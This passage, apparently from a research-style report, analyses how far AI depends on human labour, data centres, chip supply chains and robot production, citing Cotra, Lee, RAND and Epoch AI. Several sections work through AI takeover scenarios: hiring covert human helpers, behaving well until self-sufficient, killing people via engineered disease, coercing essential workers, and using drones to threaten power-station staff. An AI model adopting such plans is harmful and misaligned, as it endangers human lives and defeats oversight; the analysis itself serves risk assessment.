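Getting a particular job done was harder. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 post office pickup that drew 30 applicants but still wasn't finished. The site then claimed 70,000 members, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site and earned nothing. These accounts date from the site's first weeks. According to its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company now uses the service for "live deployments", including a laundromat with an AI manager, partly to learn how agents recover when something goes wrong.

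An AI can make up for unreliable helpers by hiring more of them. If each has a one in three chance of doing the job, and they succeed or fail independently, five helpers give an 87 per cent chance that at least one does it. But five people then know about the request, and the added risk of exposure matters a great deal if the job would make a chemist suspicious, though hardly at all if it is delivering beer.

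### The tenfold estimate

A far more capable AI might get much more out of human workers than their present managers do. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots take over the physical work. An AI would watch, listen to and advise workers through their phones, much as in the special zones of AI 2027.

Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three factors,

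2 × 3 × 2 = 12

and rounds the result down.

| Factor | Estimate | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Advice may not give an average worker the strength, practice or motivation of the best |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm | Top firms may also have better machines, locations and staff |
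| More manual workers | 2 | None; Forethought guesses how many office workers would switch | They would need training, tools and a reason to agree |

The factors also overlap. If top firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, multiplying the first two factors counts the effect of those workers twice. If the second factor already includes all of the first, the total falls from 12 to 6.

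Extra workers also need machines to work with. In a standard economic model where labour earns two thirds of all income, doubling the workforce without adding equipment raises output by

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6

and the total falls to about 5. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and the tenfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The comparison with today's best firms could be wrong in either direction. An AI might direct people better than any human manager, in which case those firms set no upper limit. The comparison also suits rich countries best. In a poor country, where average firms are further behind the world's best, good management might achieve more, though bad roads and unreliable electricity would remain.

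Even if the figure is right, the gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently. For an industry that doubles every year, it equals a little over three years of growth. The gain also depends on whole countries adopting AI management openly. An AI with a thousand secret helpers would get only the first two factors, so its helpers would produce about as much as 6,000 ordinary workers. They could run a large factory, but they couldn't supply it with steel, electricity and machine tools.

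So far, AI direction seems, if anything, to make workers less productive. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired Luna's tardy employee much sooner.

### What keeps the computers running

An AI also depends on workers it did not hire. Grid operators match the supply of electricity to demand from second to second. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they have to shut down within minutes if the cooling stops. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. Technicians replace broken fans, cables, power supplies and chips, using spare parts that other workers make and deliver.

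Faults are frequent in large installations. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Problems with the processors and their memory caused more than half of them. Software handled nearly all the interruptions by restarting the job, and people had to step in substantially only three times. This suggests that an AI could cope without human helpers, but only in the short run, because software can stop using a broken machine but can't repair it.

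The figures don't measure how long a chip lasts, because many faults disappear after a restart. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A server may therefore still work when it is no longer worth the power. An AI that couldn't buy new chips would keep using the old ones.

Data centre expansion is slow even when everyone cooperates. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, roughly double the present amount. That is an average of 114 gigawatts, or the output of more than a hundred large nuclear reactors. Builders are waiting for grid connections and are short of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a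 finished unit. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can supply, and some will never be built.

A government that wanted more data centres could shorten some of these waits by waiving permits, as the special economic zones in AI 2027 do. But this wouldn't increase the supply of transformers, so the AI would have to expand the factories that make them or generate power on site with other equipment, which it would also have to obtain.

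### Where new chips come from

Cotra lists some of the things AIs would have to do to make more of their own hardware: mine very pure quartz, produce silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build housing for the chips and power stations to run them. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer to mark out the circuits.

Very few companies can do some of these steps. Five firms make most of the world's silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and their parts come from thousands of suppliers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel run the most advanced chip factories, and TSMC, based in Taiwan, makes most AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the stacked memory those chips use.

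The short list is convenient for an AI trying to gain influence, because it would need a hold over only a few companies. But it would be a serious weakness for an AI trying to survive a disaster, because if a war or an epidemic stopped ASML or its main suppliers, nobody else could supply the machines.

Advanced chip factories also take longer to build than ordinary ones. TSMC broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024, with help from an experienced workforce in Taiwan. An AI might manage the construction better, but it would still need lithography machines, which come from other factories with their own waiting times.

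Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated Cotra in Asterisk, thinks the people matter as much as the equipment. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. He admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

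Cotra has two answers. Chip companies have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this knowledge, so the AIs may already have it by the time they need it. The AIs may also become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for jobs in chip factories, where demand is enormous, but less convincing for the many obscure suppliers further back in the chain, where automating a job may save very little money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs.

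### Killing people too early

All this supports AI Impacts' and Cotra's argument that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone before machines could replace human labour. If everyone died tomorrow, the grid would fail, probably within days and in many places within hours. The AI would stop once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

This might not deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival, but RAND's 2025 study suggests that such an AI would have trouble killing everyone. Michael Vermeer worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

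Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, because people live in too many places. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought that a combination of engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but isolated communities would survive unless the AI found some way to reach them too. Heating the planet until nobody could live on it was also possible in principle. It would take a few hundred million tonnes of gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, which is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year.

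In the disease route, the AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, hunting for survivors while power stations shut down. That is why RAND's four requirements include the ability to keep running without people. In the heating route, most of the work comes before the collapse instead. Chemical plants would have to produce enormous amounts of the gases while people were still operating them and inspectors were still checking.

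The study covers only three methods, and an AI might find others. It also concerns only extinction, not takeover.

### Waiting

The simplest reply to the argument is that the AI could wait. Cotra thinks companies will make AIs self-sufficient for ordinary commercial reasons. Once AIs can handle every part of their own production, she expects AI developers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after that. The AI would only have to behave well in the meantime. Cotra writes that every country would later depend on an entirely automated military, and that AIs could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

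How long it would have to wait is very uncertain. Cotra gives self-sufficiency better than even odds within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Waiting is risky for any particular AI because leading developers now release new models several times a year. An AI that waited a decade would have to rely on many successors to share its goals, and one honest successor could expose the plan. People would also have ten more years to improve their methods of checking what AIs want. These risks give an AI a reason to act early, even though its dependence on people is a reason to wait. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might act despite poor odds, and even a failed attempt could do a lot of damage.

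### Keeping people at work

An AI could also take control first and leave people to run the power stations, which Cotra considers plausible. The stability of this arrangement would depend on how many people the AI needed. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and count them.

Lee thinks the number will stay high because the work is spread out. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there. Other people climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. A robot may do 99 per cent of such a job and still need a person nearby for the rest.

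Tens of millions of essential workers would need food, housing, medicine and transport, so the AI would have to preserve much of the ordinary economy. The workers would also have some power over the AI. Electricians who realised what had happened could strike or cut off the electricity, though the AI could threaten them, pay them well or set them against one another. Governments have controlled reluctant populations by all three methods, so depending on workers doesn't make a takeover impossible, but it does give people a way to resist that they would lose if machines replaced them.

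Cotra worries more about what happens as AIs need fewer people. If they needed only a few thousand, or a few hundred, they could manage with defectors or prisoners. She and Lee discussed a possible halfway point, in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do the odd jobs that millions of robots can't. Lee thinks a thousand is far too few. But he accepts that an AI could direct an entire society of obedient people in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

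### Living off old chips

The boldest plan is for an AI to remove people early and run on a small stock of chips while it rebuilds industry. Suppose it starts with a million chips and can manage with 10,000. A recent AI chip typically performs 10^15 operations a second, and Cold Takes assumes that one human-level AI needs 10^14, so 10,000 chips could in theory run about 100,000 copies. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would need 15 megawatts, which a solar farm with large batteries could supply.

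If a fraction f of the chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − f)^t. The time until only one in a hundred still works is therefore

t = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − f)

The table gives the results for three assumed failure rates.

| Chips failing each year | Half still work after | 1 per cent still work after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 90 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 21 years |

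The real times would probably be shorter, since old equipment tends to fail faster, but the AI could make its supply last longer by leaving most of the chips switched off until it needed them. It might also rewrite its software so that more copies fit on each chip. Cotra suggests that AIs could multiply this way at first, without new hardware. If chip failure were the only limit, the AI would therefore have decades to work with.

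The rest of the equipment is a bigger worry, because pumps, fans, batteries and power electronics also wear out, and something with hands has to replace them. The 100,000 copies could work out how to restart a chip factory, but somebody or something would still have to clear the roads, mine the copper and repair the robots. Lee guessed that restarting the chip industry might take decades with billions of people available to help. An AI with a few thousand robots would have far fewer hands and would also have to restart the suppliers. The plan makes sense only if the AI already has robots that can maintain one another, and even then its speed would depend on how many of their own parts the robots could make.

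Cotra is a little more open to the idea. She thinks that if humans died after AIs had the necessary skills but before companies had installed enough robots, the AIs might struggle to keep the grid going, but might also find a creative way to do it.

Preparing for this would be hard to hide. Cotra points out that an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could look for. One sign would be a remote site with its own solar farm, 10,000 chips, a warehouse of spare parts and a fleet of repair robots, although from outside the site might look much like any other new data centre.

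## Humanoid robots: what they can do and how many can be built

A fleet of robots that could repair one another, and the pumps and power lines around them, would let an AI operate without hired workers. Companies are working towards such robots for commercial reasons, and many have chosen to build humanoids. Doors, stairs, tools and workbenches suit the human body, so a human-shaped robot could in principle take over a person's job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

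An AI would need many of these robots, and they would have to be skilled. A better control program can improve every robot of the same model overnight, but the number of robots can grow only as fast as factories build them.

### How robots learn

Most of today's robots learn a task by copying people. An operator steers the robot through a job, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. After many repetitions, a neural network learns to predict the next movement. Developers often start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it further on these recordings. The result, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands.

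A robot that learns by copying human operators tends to compound its errors. If its hand drifts slightly too far to the left, the camera shows a scene that no operator recorded, so the next movement is likely to be a bit worse. Recordings of people recovering from mistakes help, but every hour of recording takes an hour of somebody's time. According to IDC (2026), a market research firm, China has accumulated tens of thousands of hours of robot training data. This is a small collection, since 25 full-time operators could record 50,000 hours in a year. Developers of language models could start with decades of text that people had already written for other reasons.

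Training robots in simulation is much cheaper than training physical ones. Thousands of virtual robots practise at once, a program scores each attempt, and the network gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Physical robots can also learn by trial and error, but they wear out, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt.

### Why hands are harder than legs

Simulation has worked very well for legs. In August 2026 a humanoid called Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A running robot's motion depends mainly on its own weight and contact with a hard floor, and a simulator can represent both fairly accurately.

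A hand pushing a plug into a socket is much harder to simulate, because the result depends on friction, tiny slips and how the cable bends. The fingers also often block the camera's view of the contact point. People manage by touch. The human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, and someone with numbed fingertips will fumble for a long time with a match they could normally strike in seconds. Robots have far fewer touch sensors, which tend to be fragile, and videos of people at work don't record what their fingers felt.

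Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the current approach will fail because of this gap. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that companies won't give robots skilled hands by training them on camera footage, however much they spend. He expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had told journalists that the problem was only a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American.

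### Success rates and working hours

Robots already do some useful work with their hands, mostly by repeating the same few movements. In November 2025 the American company Figure described eleven months of work by its humanoids at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture in about 1,250 hours of running time. That averages about 26 hours a week, less than a full-time job, though the robots were still being developed.

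Physical Intelligence, another American company, reported results the same month for a model that had learned from recordings and from practice on real robots. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Another folded clothes it had never seen before, in a home that was new to it, for over two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour. The robots were arms with simple grippers rather than human-like fingers. The developers chose the tasks and ran the demonstrations themselves, but the results show that a robot can work for hours, sometimes in an unfamiliar place.

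Makers have claimed higher success rates since then. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a Swiss robot called AIR that passed a 98 per cent reliability benchmark in factories, and a 99.9 per cent success rate for RoboForce. The difference between these figures is larger than it looks. If a robot succeeds with probability p at each action, the average number of actions per failure is

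1 / (1 − p)

A robot that performs one action every 30 seconds fails about every 25 minutes if 98 per cent of its actions succeed, but only about every 8 hours if 99.9 per cent do. A repair that takes twenty such actions would be free of failures 67 per cent of the time at the lower success rate and 98 per cent of the time at the higher one.

A robot's ability to recover from failures matters as much as how often it fails. A robot that notices it has dropped a bolt and picks it up again needs no help, so one that recovers from nine out of ten failures needs a person only a tenth as often. Success at one factory task is also weak evidence of success at another. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, said in September that most uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. Its release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales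 of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), also mentions high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry.

### Whether good control can make up for poor hands

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, takes nearly the opposite view from Brooks. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that hardware doesn't hold robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

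Binder's best example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. Amputees use it to farm and weld. He reasons that if a person can do that with a hook, an AI with human-level intelligence could do a great deal with today's grippers. It could also avoid some of the difficult handling. Factories need dexterity because people designed their processes around human hands, but someone could bolt a drill to a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't have to hold the handle and pull the trigger.

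The examples show that many jobs can be done with poor hands, but not that they can be done quickly. Binder himself says that remote control was worth using only where a person couldn't be present. Someone wearing a hook also feels some of the force through the cable and harness, and has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave. A company that pays for each robot might find slow work useless, but an AI with no other way to keep its power station running might accept a repair that took five times as long.

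Brooks and Binder are also partly talking about different things. Brooks criticises a way of training today's robots, while Binder assumes an AI that can already do every remote job a person can, including those that need real-time control and spatial reasoning. Both could be right if current methods stall and something better replaces them. Having a person operate a robot remotely can show whether its hardware or its control program is the obstacle to a particular job. If the person can do the job through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough. The many humanoids that work only with a remote operator are therefore some evidence for Binder, while jobs that even a skilled operator can't do through the robot are evidence for Brooks.

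### The robot dog and the beach ball

Anthropic ran a small experiment on how well a general-purpose AI could operate a robot it had not been trained to use. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, in which eight employees with little experience of robots were randomly split into two teams of four. Only one team could use the company's AI model, Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They first steered it with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot find and retrieve the ball by itself.

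The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team had believed wrong advice on the internet and needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. The team with Claude also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

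Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that round, couldn't do the tasks alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of them in a second phase with the newer Opus 4.7 and no human team, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. The table shows the times for the work the teams had finished.

| | Four tasks both teams finished | All five tasks |
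|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| People with Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | about 10 minutes | about 12 minutes |

Opus 4.7 also needed only about a tenth as much code as the team that had used its predecessor. It still couldn't fetch the ball, though. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the ball poorly. People holding the controller learned to control the ball with some practice, by watching it drift and correcting the next push. An experienced roboticist at Anthropic wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

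The part that went quickly is the more worrying result for a takeover scenario, because an AI that broke into an unfamiliar robot might learn to see through its cameras and walk it around within minutes. The experiment didn't test the lower-level skill of moving each joint, since the robot dog could already walk, and it didn't involve hands. So it supports Binder on how quickly a good general model can take control of a machine, but it isn't evidence for or against Brooks's point about touch.

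### What factories make today

Even a perfect controller would have few humanoid robots to control. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated the production and recent growth of five types of robot.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
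| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If every trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Epoch AI doesn't trust that figure, because doubling is easier from a few hundred robots than from a few hundred thousand, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Companies buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut the price of the cheapest models to about $1,600.

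Demand for humanoids could rise abruptly if they became able to do most manual work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in about six weeks. Epoch AI therefore asked how fast production could grow if buyers suddenly wanted as many robots as they could get.

### Wartime growth

The closest precedents are wars. The table gives the factor by which annual output grew before and after each sudden rise in demand, and how much larger the second factor was.

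| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Camera-steered drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

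Epoch AI takes 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 or 2.2 gives 3.2-fold or 5.1-fold growth. To turn annual growth by a factor g into a doubling time in months, we can use

12 × ln 2 / ln g

which gives about seven months and five months, close to Epoch AI's own range of five to eight. The same method gives it 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

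Robot production could grow faster or slower than these precedents suggest. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so investors might spend more and companies might solve problems faster. But wartime governments could order car makers to stop making cars, which no robot company can do. Even in wartime, with enormous public funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

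### Factories and staff

Robot makers need factories to assemble the robots. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. It thinks new plants in most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an existing car factory in those countries is faster than building a new one. Ford converted its huge Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

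To estimate the floor space, Epoch AI used RoboFab, a factory run by the American company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI assumed that it would reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, roughly twenty times the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Around 40,000 people would build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 would work in them.

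The estimate assumes far more output than RoboFab has achieved, since it currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. But car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and a humanoid takes up no more space than a car. The staffing estimate seems less reliable. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot across 110 million square feet would mean nearly 800,000 workers. Large factories should need fewer people per robot, but even 800,000 workers wouldn't be hard to find if the wages were good.

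### Running out of gearboxes

The factories would also need parts. Epoch AI listed the components of a fairly simple humanoid and compared each with its annual world production. If the world makes P of a part each year and each robot needs n, there are enough for P/n robots a year. The part with the lowest P/n limits how many robots the whole industry can build.

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are nowhere near the limit. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than a thousandth of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and each humanoid needs six:

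3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about thirty times the output of 2025.

| Part | Humanoids a year, if robots got the entire world supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors; high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
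| Lead screws; ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The supply of cycloidal reducers is 2 million a year and each robot needs four, which also limits production to 500,000 robots a year, so building more planetary reducers alone wouldn't help. The actual limit today is lower because other machines use these parts too. If humanoids got half of the supply, factories could make 250,000 robots a year.

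Skilled hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI's humanoid has fairly crude hands, but Epoch AI notes that Tesla is moving towards hands with dozens of small motors, which could raise the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. The table implies 12 strain wave reducers per humanoid. With 36, the supply of strain wave reducers would be enough for about 330,000 robots instead of a million, and they would become the scarcest part. The argument between Brooks and Binder therefore affects how many useful robots the world can build. If simple grippers are enough, the same supply of parts can make about one and a half times as many.

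None of this is a permanent barrier. Reducer makers work to within thousandths of a millimetre but, unlike chipmakers, don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Designers could also use fewer of the scarce parts. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base should need fewer planetary reducers because it has no legs. It couldn't climb stairs, but much factory work takes place on flat floors. Brooks himself expects plenty of "humanoid" robots in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

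### If demand surges at the end of 2027

Epoch AI combined these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories might be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then grew at wartime rates for three years, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year. The study's final estimates for humanoids are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers.

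| Annual rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Epoch AI assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the build-up. It leaves out superintelligent planners and, mostly, robots that help build more robots. Its estimates are therefore a baseline for what people could do by themselves, and production might exceed them if an AI took over management.

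To match the scenario in AI 2027, AI would have to expand robot production much faster than human managers could. The scenario's special economic zones make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, about a year after the build-up begins. In Epoch AI's analysis, human managers would need three years to reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. It would help that the zones could also make simpler machines, but they would have only a few months to convert factories and multiply the supply of gearboxes. Better planning can speed up that work only to the extent that the necessary machine tools already exist.

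A humanoid robot that worked around the clock could put in about 168 hours a week, as much as four full-time people. If factories made ten million humanoids a year, and each robot were as fast and capable as a person, one year's output could replace about 40 million workers. That is in the range of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If the robots worked at half that speed, replacing the same number of workers would take two years' output. The roughly 54,000 humanoids that companies supplied between the start of 2025 and September 2026 could replace about 200,000 people at best.

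### Shipments in 2026

Growth so far in 2026 roughly fits Epoch AI's assumptions. Makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The nine-month total is more than double the total for all of 2025. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast over 50,000 shipments for the full year.

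Makers shipped an average of about 11,000 humanoids per quarter in the first half of the year and 16,000 in the third quarter. That rise implies a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the six months of 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI had expected some slowing. The third quarter's shipments amount to an annual rate of about 64,000, which would reach Epoch AI's forecast of 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every ten months. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the forecast is badly wrong.

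Nobody knows the exact number, however. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted 22,000 humanoids and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a count of 19,100 from another research firm and one of over 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. A second Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The counts probably differ partly because each group defines humanoids differently. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales, against Epoch AI's 16,000, because it included only robots taller than 140 centimetres that buyers wanted for commercial work. The highest count for early 2026 is about twice the lowest, a gap equal to eight months of growth at current rates.

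Individual companies can expand very quickly. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, shipped roughly 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. Its 19.8 per cent share of third-quarter shipments comes to about 3,200 robots, a rate of nearly 13,000 a year. American companies are well behind. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla is now converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus humanoid, and HumanoidMegaHub lists shipments for 2027.

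Forecasts for ordinary demand are much lower than Epoch AI's surge. Morgan Stanley's estimate for China is 446,000 humanoids a year by 2030, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026). Fortune reports that the research firm Omdia thinks the world could pass a million a year in the early 2030s. Infox.ru reports that Toyota alone plans to put 400,000 in its factories. Building that many would take most of a year's output of planetary reducers at the present rate.

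### What the shipped robots do

Few of these robots do the work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. About 19 per cent guide visitors or serve customers. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots.

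The extra shipments in the third quarter went mainly to shops, theme parks and public transport. AgiBot, the largest maker, may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. UBTECH's jump came largely from a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. Some service robots have moved from trials to regular operation, including those from the Chinese company Galbot in a chain of pharmacies. Most deployments in factories and warehouses are still experiments, according to Counterpoint's Ethan Qi.

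The industry has expected this to change soon. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 per cent of installations in 2027. For that to happen, their combined share would have to quadruple within about a year. UBTECH has given some reason for optimism by raising its 2026 target for its factory humanoid from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000.

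Robots that dance or pose for training videos still matter because the companies that make them learn how to make more. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September. It told Global Times that building a prototype and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Manufacturers could solve those problems while their robots were still fairly useless. Better control software might then let robots that entertain visitors load machines instead, if their hands and motors were strong enough. The shipment figures show how fast the industry can expand, but are very weak evidence of how much labour it could supply today.

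### Vacuum cleaners, drones and other existing machines

An AI looking for robots to control today would find far more without legs than with them. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots made in 2025 were robot vacuum cleaners. Many have sensors that map a house, and some have cameras, so an AI that controlled them could spy on people. But they can't open a door or pick up a screwdriver. Robots for moving goods are more useful, and companies bought 117,500 of them in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. They carry parts around warehouses and factories, usually on floors that people keep clear for them.

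Robotic arms can weld, paint and assemble, and factories have millions of them. Most are bolted to the floor and repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one product. A capable AI could reprogram them quickly, but each arm could still work only on objects that people or other machines brought within its reach.

Drones can go almost anywhere, watch people, carry small loads and attack. Ukraine has shown that workshops can make more than 2 million camera-steered drones a year without large purpose-built factories, which is why Epoch AI expects drone production to respond to a surge faster than humanoid production. But small drones usually fly for less than an hour before someone has to charge or change the battery, and they can't replace a transformer or rebuild a pump. An AI with a few million drones could threaten the people who run a power station long before it had enough robots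 to run the station without them.

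## An industry that builds copies of itself

Robots could build more robots, as well as the factories, mines and power stations that robot makers depend on. Epoch AI mostly left this possibility out of its forecasts of robot production. If machines did all the work, their number could grow the way a population does, with each new machine helping to make more. The resulting rapid growth in physical output is usually called an industrial explosion.

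The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. It follows a tape of instructions to pick out the parts it needs and join them into a duplicate of itself, then copies the tape and switches the duplicate on. Self-copying involves no paradox, but von Neumann assumed the parts were already available, and a real machine would need an industry to make them.

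### NASA's lunar factory

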